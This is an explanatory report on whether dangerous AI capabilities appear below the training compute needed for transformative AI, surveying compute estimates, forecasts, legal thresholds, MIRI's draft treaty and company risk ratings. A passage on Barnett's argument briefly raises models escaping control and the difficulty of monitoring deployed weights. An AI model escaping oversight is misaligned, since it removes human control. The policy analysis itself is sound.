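# Whether dangerous AI capabilities appear below the computing power needed for transformative AI

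## What the question asks and where training compute stands

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic that computers perform to produce an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, and because training takes large numbers of expensive chips, outsiders may be able to monitor it. Some researchers have therefore proposed capping training compute below the amount needed for AI that would transform the economy. AI systems developed under such a cap might still help people make biological weapons, attack computer networks, sway opinion on a mass scale or automate AI research.

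Dangerous cyberattack capability has already appeared below the computing power needed for transformative AI. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, Astra meets the highest danger threshold for cybersecurity in the company's own safety rules. AI has not yet transformed the economy. For the other three abilities, the evidence varies in kind and strength. A cap on training compute at the level of today's largest runs would come too late to prevent what existing models can do. A lower cap would help only until better methods made the same abilities possible with less compute than the cap allows.

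### The terms

Training compute is measured in floating point operations (FLOP). The AXRP podcast episode *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024) defines one FLOP as a multiplication or addition of two numbers. The largest known training runs take several times 10²⁶ FLOP.

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It covers pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text and other data, and the reinforcement learning and other post-training that follow. Most published figures for training compute come from the database of Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute. Its *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) applies the term only to the final run, which excludes the experiments that precede it, though a company may spend more on those experiments than on the run.

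Inference compute is the computation a finished model uses each time someone runs it. Users can increase it, for example by letting the model reason for longer, and often get better results. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by how efficient the training methods are relative to those of a reference year. For example, 10²⁵ FLOP used with methods three times as efficient as those of 2023 equals 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 terms.

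Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. A dangerous capability is one that could contribute substantially to a catastrophe, through misuse or loss of control over the system. Companies and governments try to catch such capabilities by defining thresholds in advance and requiring stronger safeguards for models that reach them. OpenAI has two thresholds, High for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical for models that could open new ones. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) explains that in cybersecurity, Critical means a model can potentially discover new flaws in well-defended systems and exploit them without a person directing each step.

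### D, T and C

Let D be the least training compute that yields a given dangerous capability with the methods of a given date. Let T be the training compute that transformative AI needs with the same methods, and let C be the ceiling on training compute. The question is whether, for each capability, D ≤ C < T at the ceilings that people propose or that a chip shortage would impose. If so, the ceiling would hold back transformative AI but not the dangerous capability.

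Biological weapons, cyberattacks and mass persuasion matter here because a small group with a capable model could use them to do great harm long before AI becomes transformative. Automated AI research also matters because it helps methods improve faster, which lowers T as well as D for the other three.

Each capability has its own D, which falls as methods improve. Suppose a capability needs a fixed amount of effective compute, E, and the methods of date t are a(t) times as efficient as those of the reference year. Then D(t) = E / a(t). If the ceiling C is a tenth of D today, it no longer rules out the capability once methods are ten times as efficient. At a threefold gain per year (a round number for illustration), that takes ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1 years. T falls too. If methods improve by the same yearly factor g for both, and a fixed ceiling starts below D, then D reaches the ceiling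 ln(T/D) / ln g years before T does. A lower ceiling delays both events without changing the interval between them.

Real improvements are less even than this. Around September 2024, developers made post-training far more productive by teaching models to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques cut the pretraining needed for a given performance roughly tenfold. In its illustration, a model that would have taken $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could be matched with $20 million of pretraining and the same amount of post-training. Epoch calls the estimate rough, and the size of the reduction depends on the test, so D presumably fell much further for some capabilities than for others.

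Observations can only set an upper bound on D. If a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP shows an ability, D is at most 10²⁶ FLOP and may be far lower. A failed test doesn't prove that D is higher, because the same model might show the ability with better tools or more inference compute. Epoch also notes that a developer can use a large model to generate training data for a small one, which makes it unclear whether the small model's total should include the compute used to train the large one. For a ceiling adopted after the large model exists, the small model's own compute seems the better figure, because the large model has already been trained.

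T is even harder to estimate, because nobody has observed it. Axios reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters he personally believes the company has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that Astra might mark its arrival. If he is right, T could be close to the compute already in use, even though the economic effects have not yet appeared. A ceiling on compute at today's level would then prevent neither dangerous capabilities nor transformative AI.

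### How large today's training runs are

Many developers do not publish their training compute, so Epoch AI estimates it in several ways, which its *Estimation* describes. When Epoch knows a model's size and training data, it counts operations. For the transformer models behind today's chatbots, compute is about 6 × parameters × training examples × passes through the data. For Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens (word fragments), this gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. When Epoch knows only the hardware, it multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that peak they reach in practice, typically 30 to 50 percent for large runs.

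When neither is available, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores. It found that this method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average for models with known compute, and it does not use the method for reasoning models, whose heavy inference compute distorts the comparison. Epoch also warns against using these estimates to study how performance depends on compute. This matters for any estimate of D, because a compute figure inferred from a model's abilities is not evidence of how much compute those abilities need.

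| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Standing of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Estimate by Epoch AI, low precision |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Estimate by Epoch AI, high precision |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Estimate by Epoch AI, low precision |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Estimate by Epoch AI, speculative |
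| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | Estimate by Epoch AI |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁵ | Estimate by Epoch AI, uncertain |
| Claude Mythos (Anthropic) | 2026 | 1 to 1.3 × 10²⁷ | Guess on an internet forum |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | none published | OpenAI disclosed only the number of chips |

None of the FLOP figures in the table was disclosed by the model's developer, and the error bars are wide. Epoch's general database gives 90 percent intervals of a factor of 3 either way for "confident" estimates, 10 for "likely" ones and 31 for "speculative" ones. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes the data, defines "speculative" as a best guess from sources that Epoch considers informative but does not have confidence in. Taken at face value, the speculative interval puts Claude Opus 4 between 5 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch's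 note on the model gives a narrower range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶, based on a comparison with Anthropic's smaller models. Even the GPT-4 figure is less certain than its two digits suggest. Its entry in the list of large models is marked "low-precision", and Epoch elsewhere cites it as an example of a speculative estimate because the hardware details came from secondhand reports.

Less is public about training runs in 2026. An Epoch AI overview from about September 2026 still named Grok 4 as the largest known run, and estimated that frontier training compute had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. OpenAI's Astra may have used more compute than Grok 4. OpenAI told reporters that Astra came from its largest training run ever, on more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas, and PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* identifies them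 as Nvidia's Grace Blackwell generation. Each of those chips can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and twice as many in less precise 8-bit arithmetic. At 40 percent of peak speed, 100,000 of them would pass Grok 4's estimated total in one to two months, depending on the precision, and would perform between 8 × 10²⁶ and 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months. OpenAI has published neither the length of the run nor its precision, so these figures show only what the disclosed hardware could do.

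The training compute figure for Claude Mythos is a guess based on stated assumptions. A comment under *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, assumes a 300-megawatt cluster equivalent to about 200,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, three months of training in 8-bit arithmetic and 40 percent utilization. It gets 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP and applies that figure to OpenAI's model of the same period too. Vladimir Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* gives the same number for "probably Mythos 5, possibly GPT-5.5", but Nesov appears to have written the comment as well, so the two estimates are probably not independent.

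In autumn 2025, Epoch analyst Josh You told Transformer (*Where have the really big AI models gone?*) that he expected no new pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027. Such a run would take at least 200,000 chips, and he thought OpenAI had begun the year with about 500,000. Chip supply has since become less of a constraint. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that by December 2025 Anthropic was using the equivalent of 1.2 million H100s and OpenAI 1.7 million, so a 200,000-chip run would have used a sixth of Anthropic's capacity or less than an eighth of OpenAI's. Runs of about 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026 are therefore plausible, but the firmest public estimates of training compute still go no higher than 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

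### A cap on each run and a frozen stock of chips

A ceiling can come about in two ways. A law or treaty can forbid any single training run above C. Or a war, disaster or embargo can stop the supply of new chips, so that developers have only the ones they already own.

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Under a legal cap on each run, companies could still buy more chips and use them for more runs below the limit, for serving users and for experiments that improve methods and so lower D. The effect of a cap also depends on what counts as one run. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) treats the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as a single model, because DeepSeek made the second by post-training the first. A law that counted such models separately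 would let a developer pass C in stages.

With a frozen stock, by contrast, total computing power stops growing, but nobody sets C. The largest possible run depends on how many chips an owner will commit and for how long, and owners now commit only a small part of what they have. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and serving users, and that in 2024 most of the R&D compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. If OpenAI had put half of its December 2025 chips into one run for three months, at 40 percent utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, the run would have used about 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, five times the estimate for Grok 4.

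That calculation ignores the difficulty of training across many sites, but a single site already has a lot of compute. Lee (2025) calculated that the largest data center in December 2025 could do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs a month. Three months of training one model at that rate would use about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Leading developers could also get more chips from other owners, since Epoch AI estimates that the top five together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute.

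Owners could also train for longer. Longer training has accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, although Epoch AI thinks this trend may end around 2027. Developers limit the length of runs partly because they can wait and start again with better chips, and a freeze would remove that reason.

All of this costs money. You, the Epoch analyst, said that tying up half of OpenAI's chips for three months "would be pretty irresponsible", given how much the company needs them for customers and experiments. A government that wanted one very large model might judge differently. Either way, if chip supply halted, C could still rise to several times the size of the largest run before the halt until the fixed stock of chips limited it.

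Existing models would remain usable under both kinds of ceiling, because their weights are files that owners can copy and running them takes far fewer chips than training them did. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP would exist by the start of 2027. A cap at that level, taking effect then, would forbid new training runs above it but would leave those models in use unless a separate rule covered them.

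## Estimates of the compute transformative AI needs, and the ceilings proposed below them

Every estimate of T, the training compute needed for transformative AI, is a forecast. The best-known forecasts date from 2020 and 2023. One compares AI training with the computation in biological brains, another models how AI speeds up its own development, and a third extrapolates from the accuracy of language models. All of them put T far above the compute used in training runs at the time. Training methods have since improved faster than the forecasters assumed, so these forecasts are now mainly of historical interest, but they still show how uncertain T is.

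### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) estimates how much compute a transformative model would need using 2020 methods. Cotra had no such model to measure, so she used the human brain as a stand-in and estimated the computation behind it in several ways, which she called anchors.

The smallest estimate is based on the computation a human brain performs from infancy to peak productivity. Cotra put the brain at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and the period at about 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years. That gives 10²⁴ FLOP, about ten times what DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II.

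Cotra doubted that so little compute would be enough, so she multiplied the figure by about 1,000. Existing models had needed far more experience than people do. GPT-3 had processed about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar had played for 10,000 lifetimes. Babies may also be born with useful knowledge from evolution. She called the size of the adjustment somewhat arbitrary. She also reasoned that if a training run like AlphaStar's could produce transformative AI, some company would already have done it, so she ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of values up to 10²⁷. This second adjustment moved the median of the lifetime estimate from about 10²⁷ to about 10²⁸ FLOP.

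The largest estimate covers the whole evolution of animals with neurons, which took about 10¹⁶ seconds. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any moment and that each performed about 10⁴ FLOP per second, as a nematode worm might. That gives 10²⁵ FLOP per second, or 10⁴¹ FLOP in all.

Between these extremes lie three estimates for a neural network of roughly brain-like power. They use the formula

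training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model does while processing as much data as a person handles in one second. Cotra set it at about 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her figure for the brain. P is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10¹⁴, and K × P^α is the number of training samples a model of that size needs, with α around 0.8. H is the "effective horizon length", roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. A word or so may be enough for learning to write grammatical English, but each sample might have to last a year for learning to carry out a year-long project. Cotra named H as her biggest source of uncertainty. Increasing its typical value from half a minute to a year raises the estimate from about 10³¹ to about 10³⁸ FLOP.

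Another estimate uses the same brain-like computation and long horizon but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. Cotra weighted the estimates and combined them with forecasts of spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress. According to Epoch AI's 2022 summary, she put the chance of transformative AI before 2030 at about 8 percent, and her median estimate was 2050.

The forecast of algorithmic progress turned out to be the weak point. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares Cotra's assumptions with Epoch AI's later measurements. Cotra expected training methods to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but Epoch measured a gain of about 3 times. The last column of the table shows the effect on T by dividing Cotra's medians by 3⁶, or about 730, to account for six years of threefold annual progress.

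| Anchor | Weight | Median with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Same, with 2026 methods (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 5% | 10²⁸ | 1 × 10²⁵ |
| Neural network, short horizon | 20% | 10³¹ | 1 × 10²⁸ |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10³³ | 4 × 10³⁰ |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 4 × 10³¹ |
| Neural network, long horizon | 15% | 10³⁸ | 1 × 10³⁵ |
| Evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ | 1 × 10³⁸ |
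| More than any anchor | 10% | none | none |

The conversion is crude, and Cotra warned that efficiency gains on narrow benchmarks may overstate the gains on a transformative task. Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is dozens of times the converted lifetime figure. Since the economy has not been transformed, the lifetime anchor was probably too low, unless the economic effects are delayed. The short-horizon figure is less than 30 times Grok 4's compute, and about five times what half of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have performed in three months. The medium-horizon figure, which Cotra thought most likely, is about 80,000 times Grok 4's compute.

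The retrospective considers the short-horizon estimate refuted because models can already do most tasks that take people seconds, without being AGI. That inference is loose, because Cotra's horizon describes the feedback a model needs in training, which can span much less time than the tasks it later performs. By early 2026, models that had learned largely by predicting the next word could do software tasks that take people hours. This arguably supports the idea that short-horizon training carries over to longer work, and so also supports the lower values of T.

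### Davidson's takeoff model and the Direct Approach

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson asked how long the world would take to get from AI that could readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. In his model, partly capable AI does some of the research that improves chips and software. This makes effective compute grow faster, which leads to more capable AI.

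Davidson adopted a high estimate of the compute AGI needs, with a median of 10³⁶ FLOP using 2020 methods, and called it highly uncertain. His best guess was that AI able to do 20 percent of tasks would need only a ten-thousandth as much. For a compute ceiling, that ratio matters more than the total. If a dangerous capability appears at about the 20 percent level and methods improve threefold a year, a fixed ceiling that starts below both requirements would stop excluding the capability about 8.4 years before it stopped excluding AGI. One early reader of the model preferred a requirement of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP and a ratio of 100. The smaller ratio would halve the interval to 4.2 years. No measurement has settled the ratio, and dangerous capabilities need not appear at the 20 percent level.

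The Direct Approach, which Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu published in 2023, avoids brains altogether. It starts from scaling laws, which describe how a language model's prediction error falls as training compute rises. In simplified form,

L(C) = E + k × C^(−s)

C is the training compute, L is the average error per word (the "cross-entropy loss"), E is the part of that error that no model could remove because human text is partly unpredictable, and k and s are constants fitted to experiments. The excess error, L − E, also measures how much evidence each word gives an ideal judge trying to tell the model's text from a person's. A judge who needs total evidence B can therefore identify the model's text after about B / (L − E) words.

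Barnett and Besiroglu reasoned that a model whose text stays indistinguishable from human writing over the length of a scientific paper can presumably do the intellectual work of writing one. The compute this needs is an upper bound, since a model could be useful without imitating people perfectly. The bound is enormous because, with the scaling exponent s at about 0.15, as in DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" scaling law, making the undetectable text ten times as long takes several million times as much compute. Barnett's central estimate for transformative AI was 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP with 2022 methods, and he treated 10⁴⁰ as a hard upper bound.

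Later critics doubted that the method could set a ceiling. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, considered the method when choosing a threshold for its own proposal. Its researchers objected that prediction error means little until someone ties it to real-world abilities, and that scaling laws assume fixed algorithms and data quality, while both were improving quickly. A curve of pretraining error would also have missed the gains from the reasoning techniques of 2024.

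Davidson's model has fared better, though with different inputs. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that John Crox reran it in 2025 with Epoch AI's measurements. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it had grown 10.7-fold. The measured values moved the model's date for AGI from 2043 to 2030. Crox also argued for a lower compute requirement (T), because AI systems could apparently already automate 1 to 10 percent of AI research tasks, earlier than the original requirement implied.

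Newer forecasts estimate the compute requirement from AI's performance instead of from biology. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates the effective compute needed for an "automated coder" from the trend in the length of coding tasks that models can complete, as measured by the evaluation organization METR. The group defines an automated coder as an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecast places a major step toward transformative AI, though not transformative AI itself, within a few years of compute growth.

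### How much room there is below T

Cotra's raw figures span 17 orders of magnitude, from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ FLOP. In a comment on MIRI's explanation of its threshold, one reader suggested that an even lower figure, 10²⁰ FLOP, might be enough for superintelligence. A single H100 chip could do that much computation in about 27 hours.

Those who expect transformative AI soon mostly put T near today's frontier. Greg Brockman of OpenAI thinks his company may already have reached AGI, and Kokotajlo expects an automated coder by 2028. If they are right, there is little or no gap between the compute needed for dangerous capabilities and T, so a ceiling low enough to hold back those capabilities would hold back transformative AI too. For automated AI research, the gap could vanish entirely, because an AI that does the research can find methods that bring T below the ceiling.

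The case for a large gap rests on the older estimates. If T is about 4 × 10³¹ FLOP, as Cotra's medium-horizon estimate implies for 2026, developers could multiply the size of their runs by 1,000 and still fall far short of it. Every seriously proposed ceiling would then hold back transformative AI, at least at first, and dangerous capabilities could appear anywhere in the wide range below T. But some forecasters behind these estimates now expect transformative AI sooner. By 2022, Cotra had brought her median date forward to 2040. Distant dates now come mostly from people who expect current methods to fail however much compute developers use. On that view, T has no finite value for today's methods, and AI could remain dangerous without becoming transformative until someone invents better ones.

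The evidence of the past six years favors the lower part of the range, but it doesn't show that the largest training runs are close to T. Algorithms have improved faster than Cotra assumed, which cuts the compute her estimates imply for 2026 to about 1/150 of what her assumptions would have given. Most of her anchors are still thousands of times above the largest known training run.

### Lines that trigger duties and lines that prohibit

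Governments have set compute thresholds without settling on a value for T. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains that the developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including the compute used for later fine-tuning. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

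President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and to share the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³ FLOP, a thousand times lower. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

None of these laws forbids training a model above its compute threshold, so they don't set ceilings in the sense of C. Models have legally passed both the European threshold (GPT-4 in 2023, by Epoch AI's estimate) and the Californian one (Grok 3 and Grok 4).

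Researchers and campaigners have proposed real ceilings. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop training above a threshold through controls on chips and data centers. They don't specify the threshold, but suggest that a panel of experts revise it, lowering it when a model reaches a given level on a broad set of tests with less compute than earlier models needed.

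MIRI's proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), is a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². It would also ban further training of existing models beyond 10²³ FLOP, since a developer could otherwise start from a model that already exceeds the limit.

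| Line | Training compute (FLOP) | Status | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | In force | Notification, testing and risk reduction |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force | Published safety plans and reports |
| US order, general models | 10²⁶ | Revoked in 2025 | Reports to the government |
| US order, biological-sequence models | 10²³ | Revoked in 2025 | Reports to the government |
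| MIRI draft, monitoring | 10²² | Proposed | Approval and monitoring |
| MIRI draft, further training of existing models | 10²³ | Proposed | Ban |
| MIRI draft, new models | 10²⁴ | Proposed | Ban |

The draft treaty also restricts research, because better algorithms would make a fixed compute threshold less effective over time. Monitored runs could use only methods on an approved list. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body could change the thresholds immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to it. People could keep using existing models.

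### MIRI's reasons for 10²⁴

A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is about a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4 and one five-hundredth of the estimate for Grok 4. MIRI estimates that a training run at this limit would cost about a million dollars. It gives four main reasons for setting the limit so low.

A compute limit should let the world have the most capable AI it can without substantially raising the risk of catastrophe. Setting the limit too low gives up a great deal of value and setting it too high is very dangerous, but MIRI's researchers write that nobody knows how high is too high.

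Their second consideration is that nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence, an automated AI researcher or a model with any other notable dangerous capability. MIRI therefore calls its own limit a gamble. It bets that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little for superintelligence with the algorithms and data that exist when the treaty begins, and that 10²² FLOP will remain too little even if some researchers secretly develop better methods afterward.

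MIRI also thinks current models may be close to some of the dangerous capabilities. AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out that their models would substantially help novices with biological and chemical weapons, and there were anecdotal reports of AI speeding up work inside the companies. MIRI is particularly worried about automated AI research, because if it spread widely, governments would find it very hard to verify that nobody was doing forbidden research.

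The last consideration is caution, because so much is uncertain. MIRI compares the world to a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff ahead but not how far, and so should brake.

MIRI expects its treaty to take effect one or two years after being proposed, by which time the same compute would produce better models. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a run at the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would then match a run of 3 to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP using 2025 methods. That range includes two near-frontier models of 2025 that MIRI cites for comparison, DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴. Even this low ceiling might therefore allow new models as capable as those. A higher ceiling would be easier to enforce, since a run on 100,000 chips is far more conspicuous than one on 1,000, but MIRI gave that advantage little weight. The treaty would leave clusters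 of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and such a cluster would need about two years at full speed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

MIRI's limit happens to equal Cotra's raw figure for the computation in one human life, though MIRI does not mention the brain among its reasons. If that figure is about right, a human brain learns everything it knows with no more computation than the limit allows, although evolution gives it a head start. The limit can therefore work only as long as nobody finds a training method nearly as efficient as the brain's, which is why the draft restricts research as well as compute.

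One reader raised the political objection that the proposed ceiling is far below anything current regulators consider risky and may strike policymakers as extreme. A more basic problem is that MIRI chose it to prevent superintelligence and regarded the frontier models of the time as not yet dangerous in that sense. OpenAI's rating of GPT-6 Astra has made that judgment out of date for the misuse of AI in cyberattacks, and a ban on new training runs would not apply to Astra, which has already been trained.

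### When models under the line are dangerous

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, August 2026) argues that a training ceiling works only if advanced models need large clusters that inspectors can monitor, and if models that developers can train below the ceiling stay harmless. This is Peter Barnett of MIRI, a coauthor of the draft treaty, not the Matthew Barnett of the Direct Approach.

Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can cause a catastrophe directly, if it can substantially help to develop another model that could, or if someone could modify it to do either. A coding model that poses no direct threat may therefore still count as catastrophically dangerous.

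Several developments could undermine a compute ceiling. Better algorithms could bring dangerous models under the ceiling and within reach of small clusters that nobody monitors. Governments would then have to lower the ceiling. Barnett cites estimates of algorithmic progress from 3-fold to 60-fold a year and considers this progress almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can make researchers forget a method. He thinks control through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card were ever enough to train a dangerous model. Developers might also learn to spread one large training run over many small, permitted clusters, or make a modest model dangerous by giving it much more inference compute.

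Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use, which Barnett considers much harder than controlling training. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so inspectors would have to watch small clusters as well as large data centers. They would also have to either recognize forbidden work or confirm that the chips run only approved models. Deleting the model would not be enough, because the weights of the largest open models fit into about a terabyte and ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines. Even a government that deleted every copy might be unable to prove it to a rival. Barnett thinks that if the weights became public, stopping people from running them could become effectively impossible.

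In terms of D and C, Barnett argues that C must stay below D for as long as the ceiling is in force. Even one late adjustment may be too late, because lowering C after a developer has trained a dangerous model does not restore the earlier situation. He doubts that governments would recognize in advance when C needs to be lowered, so he recommends that they start tracking chips and developing ways to monitor them now, before deciding whether to impose a halt.

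Heim and Koessler had proposed a more limited role for compute two years earlier. They call it an imperfect proxy for risk, because some models trained with a lot of compute pose little danger and some trained with little could be very dangerous. They would use a compute threshold as an initial filter to pick out models for closer examination. Regulators would then use tests of a model's abilities and risk assessments to decide which safeguards it needs. Precautionary measures could start at the threshold, as long as regulators could lift them if they proved unnecessary.

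Compute has advantages over the alternatives as a filter. Developers can estimate it before training starts, outsiders such as cloud providers can check it, and it rises with cost, so the rules spare small companies. Effective compute or measured capabilities would track risk better, but they are harder to measure, and nobody can test a model before it exists. Heim and Koessler would lower the threshold as algorithms improve, and raise it if models above it turn out to be safe or if the rules cover too many small developers.

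They recommended counting only pretraining compute, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much. Yet they also cited estimates that post-training improvements could raise a model's capabilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. The recommendation has become weaker since developers taught models to reason at length, because a filter that ignores post-training would now miss more of what makes a model capable. The EU's law and SB 53 both count post-training compute.

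The filter argument addresses the objection that compute is a poor measure of danger, but it does not solve Barnett's problem, because a dangerous model trained with less compute than the threshold escapes a filter just as it escapes a ban. Heim and Koessler accept that this can happen and rely partly on other laws to cover such models. Barnett thinks even one catastrophically dangerous model may be too many, so he cannot accept that risk.

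The two positions differ mainly over when it is too late to act. If the danger lies in how people use a model, a regulator can wait until it is trained and tested, then demand safeguards before release. That may work for models that could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, if the company keeps the weights secure. If the model can escape control, or if thieves or rival states can take it, testing after training comes too late, and only a limit on training itself would help. MIRI accepts compute as a crude measure because it is the only quantity a government can limit before the model exists.

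## What AI companies have declared about their own models

AI companies already test their models after training and publish their conclusions. The largest companies rate their models against thresholds in their own safety frameworks. If a company correctly declares that a model has reached a threshold, D for that capability is no higher than the model's training compute, but a declaration that a model falls short is much weaker evidence about D.

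### OpenAI's ratings

The most recent ratings are in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers the abilities and safeguards of two models the company released on November 17. OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. For AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research, it rates Astra High and Sol below High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI says Astra is the first model rated High for self-improvement that it has deployed outside the company, in a statement quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

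Under its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against such targets when given only a general goal.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model is High in biology and chemistry if it gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It is Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole process of making a threat without human intervention. For self-improvement, a model is High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a strong mid-career research engineer assisting each of them would have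 in 2024, and Critical if it fully automates AI research.

OpenAI's cybersecurity rating for its models rose from High to Critical in less than two months. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 9, 2026), OpenAI treated all three models as High for cybersecurity and for biology and chemistry, but none as High for self-improvement. It later announced that, after new test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. By September 1, it had stated that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold, and Astra's system card (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as the company's first model to do so.

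OpenAI rates Sol Critical for cybersecurity, its top level, but Sol does not reach even the lower threshold for self-improvement. This suggests that, by OpenAI's thresholds, a model can become a formidable attacker before it can help every researcher as much as an engineer would. That fits the worry that a ceiling on computing power could hold back automated research and still permit dangerous cyberattacks. But Sol is only one model, and developers can train a model harder on one skill than on another.

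OpenAI has not rated any of its models above High in biology. Mowshowitz reports that the GPT-6.2 models did slightly worse than their predecessor on the tests for High and slightly better on those for Critical. He doubts they deserve a Critical rating, but he is not confident of this.

### Anthropic's ratings

Anthropic releases its strongest models in two versions with identical weights. Claude Fable is open to everyone and has strict filters for biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos has looser filters and is available only to vetted users. Anthropic assesses dangerous biology capabilities in the Mythos version because Fable's filters would hide what the model can do.

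Anthropic's *System Card* for Mythos 5.1 (September 1, 2026) defines two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capability if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It has CB-2 capability if it can replace the scarce human expertise currently needed to create novel weapons. According to Anthropic, a well-funded team with such a model could do, from start to finish, work that would otherwise require hiring one of a few world-leading specialists.

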